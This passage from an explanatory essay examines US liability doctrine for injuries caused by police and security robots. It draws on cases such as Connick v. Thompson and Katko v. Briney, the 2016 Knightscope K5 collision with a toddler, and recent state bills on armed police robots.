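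Cities do not have this immunity, but they are liable under the main federal civil rights statute only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. A private employer, by contrast, is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work. Inadequate training can count as a city policy if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. Deliberate indifference is much harder to prove than carelessness, and past events are important in deciding whether it existed.

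To prove deliberate indifference, claimants ordinarily need to show a pattern of similar violations. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison in Louisiana, 14 of them on death row, after prosecutors in New Orleans withheld a laboratory report showing that the robber's blood type did not match his. A jury awarded him $14 million because the district attorney had not trained his staff to disclose such evidence. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. Four earlier Louisiana rulings against the same office did not establish a pattern because none concerned scientific or physical evidence.

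The Court had described an exception in *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), a case about a woman who received no medical care in police custody. A city that arms its officers knows for certain that some will have to arrest fleeing suspects. The need to teach them when they may shoot is so obvious that a city could be liable for not teaching them, even without a pattern of earlier shootings.

In *Bryan County v. Brown* (1997), an Oklahoma sheriff had hired a relative with convictions for assault and battery and for resisting arrest. While working as a reserve deputy, the relative pulled a woman from a car and threw her to the ground, badly injuring her knees. The Supreme Court held that the county would be liable for hiring him only if a proper review of his background would have made it plainly obvious that he would violate someone's rights in this particular way. It decided by five votes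 to four that the evidence did not show this.

No court appears to have applied these cases to a robot, so this example applies them by analogy. Suppose a city's police department buys the hospital robot's arm, mounted on a wheeled base. The department cites the arm's 20,000 clean encounters and uses it to hold people during arrests, a use nobody has tested. One person in five pulls away, and the arm injures half of those who do, using force that would be excessive under *Graham*.

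The arm would then injure someone in about one arrest out of ten. The Supreme Court has never said how many violations make a pattern, but if a judge required four similar ones, the city would reach that number after about 40 arrests. The first four people injured would not recover damages from the city by showing a pattern. Injuries in other cities might give the city earlier warning, because robots with the same controller are more alike than police officers in two different cities. However, a court as strict as the one in *Connick* might not count those injuries.

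The injured person would do better to rely on *Canton*. Any police chief knows that people under arrest pull away, and the city has given its officers an arm that can push with 700 newtons. The need to find out how the arm reacts when someone pulls on it is about as obvious as the need to tell officers when they may shoot. The arm's clean record does not rebut this argument, because it includes almost no cases in which someone pulled.

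The city could reply that *Canton* is about training people, and that the city relied on the maker's expertise. *Connick* would give it some support, because the Court thought that a district attorney could generally rely on prosecutors' legal education and professional duties. This reply would be reasonable if the maker had tested the arm for arrests. Without such tests, the robot is more like an untrained armed recruit than a qualified lawyer.

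*Bryan County* would favour the city. Someone who checked the robot's record before buying it would have found no injuries, so this injury would not have been plainly obvious from the record. A sensible lawyer would therefore challenge the city's failure to test the arm rather than its choice of robot.

Isaacs and colleagues would also hold police responsible when they give a robot a task it was not designed for, or use it where a malfunction would be especially dangerous. Their example is the New York police putting a patrol robot of nearly 400 pounds in the Times Square subway station, which has crowds, narrow platforms and deep tracks. They expect the courts to leave some victims without compensation, so they suggest a fund, paid for by robot makers and buyers, like the one for Americans injured by vaccines.

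### Spring guns and private guards

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so ordinary tort law normally governs the use of force by a private company's guard or robot. The closest precedent, *Katko v. Briney* (1971), concerns a much simpler machine. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that people kept breaking into. In June 1967 they fixed a shotgun to a bed frame and wired it to fire when someone opened the bedroom door. Five weeks later Marvin Katko broke in to take old bottles and fruit jars, and the gun destroyed much of his lower right leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award.

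The court reasoned that the law values human safety above property. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot an unarmed thief in an empty house if they had been there, so they could not use a device to do it in their absence. A clean record would not have helped them either, because if nobody had opened that door for 30 years, the gun would have hurt no one in that time but been just as dangerous.

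Unlike a spring gun, a robot may be able to tell people apart. The gun would have shot a child or a firefighter as well as a thief, while a robot might let the child and the firefighter pass. That removes one objection to spring guns but not the one that decided the case, because the force was unlawful even though Katko was a thief, the sort of person the Brineys wanted to stop. To avoid the same result, a robot would have to recognise when a person in its place could lawfully use the same force. The judge at Katko's trial told the jury that such a device could be justified against an intruder who was endangering human life. If a robot restrained someone who was attacking a cleaner, its owner would have a real defence. In an empty building the robot has only property to protect, so its owner could justify moderate force at most.

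Attackers are also hard to recognise reliably because they are so rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who meet a warehouse robot is endangering someone's life, and that the robot has used no force in 20,000 encounters with harmless people. By the 3/n rule, it might still use force on up to 1.5 in 10,000 harmless people. At that limit, even if it recognised every attacker, three in five of the people it used force on would be harmless. The record also includes no encounters with attackers, so it is no evidence that the robot would recognise one.

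### The Knightscope collision

The best-known injury involving a security robot occurred in Palo Alto in 2016, when a K5 collided with a toddler. The collision involved no decision to use force. According to Knightscope, the boy, Harwin Cheng, ran towards the robot, it veered left to avoid him, and he ran backwards into its front quarter. The robot stopped, the boy fell, and it resumed its patrol after his parents picked him up. KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* reports the company's statement that video from the robot did not show it knocking a child down.

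The boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, gave a different account. She said the robot hit her son's head and he fell face down (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). She also said the robot kept moving forward and ran over his foot (The Stanford Daily, 2016, *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall*). His foot was bruised and swollen, which does not prove her account but fits it better than a fall after the robot had stopped. If a wheel carried even a quarter of the robot's 300 pounds, it would have pressed on the foot with about 330 newtons, more than twice the limit for clamping an adult's hand.

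Knightscope said that the K5 had nearly 30 sensors and could detect its surroundings at distances from less than an inch to over 300 feet. To support premise 2, the company would need to know how many of the thousands of encounters it cited involved a toddler who ran at the robot and then turned back. It said that people had documented the encounters on social media, but people who post pictures with a robot have usually approached it on purpose, and many stand still for the photograph. If 100 of the encounters had involved a running toddler, all without injury, the 3/n rule would put the chance of injury in such an encounter at no more than 3 in 100, a limit too high to be very reassuring in a shopping centre.

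Premise 4 is no stronger. Knightscope claimed only that there had been no "reported incidents". The robot's own sensors had missed this collision, so the record depended on what parents and guards chose to report. A guard told the parents about an earlier injury, which is unconfirmed, and an article in the AI Incident Database (2016) says the same robot caused it. If so, the robot had already shown that it could hurt someone, and the injury was missing from the company's record.

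### Police and security robots in 2025 and 2026

Most robots that American police have used to apply force were operated by a person. In 2016 police in Dallas attached a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a sniper who had shot five officers dead. Joh notes in *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks* that the robot was remote-controlled and that its designers had not intended it to hurt people. Years of safe bomb disposal would not have shown whether it was safe to use this way. In June 2026 *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) reported that sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County had taken a suspect's weapon with a magnet on a drone. The following month San Diego's city council unanimously approved a robotic tactical vehicle for its police, according to Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy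 new TAC-CAT* (2026).

Patrol robots like the K5 are more autonomous, and some patrol without supervision, but they mainly watch and record. Many robots combine remote control with some autonomy. An operator may steer while the software avoids collisions or controls the gripper, so a person may not have chosen every movement of a "remote-controlled" robot.

The digital-rights group EFF reported in 2026 that the company Campus Guardian Angel planned trials that autumn in schools in Georgia and Florida, with drones that can crash into a gunman or spray irritants. EFF objects that the company's demonstrations show drones hitting stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. Even hitting every mannequin would show little about how the drones would perform in a corridor full of running children.

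No general American rule requires a human decision before a police robot uses force. Isaacs and colleagues found in 2023 that federal aviation rules prohibited arming drones and that seven states had passed laws on the subject, but they found almost nothing covering robots on the ground. Guariglia (2026) therefore goes too far on drones by writing in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protect people from armed police drones and robots. In 2022 San Francisco briefly allowed its police to kill with robots if a senior officer approved, then reversed the decision after public protests.

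State lawmakers have mostly proposed banning weapons on robots instead of requiring a human to decide when robots use force. The bill described in the California Senate's *AB 2681* would have prohibited anyone from making, selling or operating an armed robot, whether it acted on commands or on sensor data, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Calif. Governor Vetoes Bill Prohibiting Weaponizing Police Drones, Robots* quotes his objection that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of hiding with less-lethal force.

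The California bill defined a weapon as a device designed to threaten, incapacitate, injure or kill. A strong robot arm designed to carry trays would not have met that definition, although it can crush a hand. A New York bill, which was in committee in January 2026, is broader. Legilist's *S 3049* (2025) summarises it as prohibiting police from using armed robots, robots for surveillance, and unarmed robots that could injure someone. The last category would cover the arresting arm, but perhaps also a bomb-disposal robot, which few people would want to ban.

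Isaacs and colleagues would prohibit autonomous weapons outright. If a city insists on arming remote-controlled robots, they would lock the weapon until a supervisor approves its use, and they suggest allowing force only where it replaces something deadlier. Such a lock works well for a Taser, because the supervisor approves one discharge whose strength the maker has fixed. A robot arm that holds people would also need its own force limiter, because a supervisor can approve the hold but cannot react fast enough to keep the force within safe limits.
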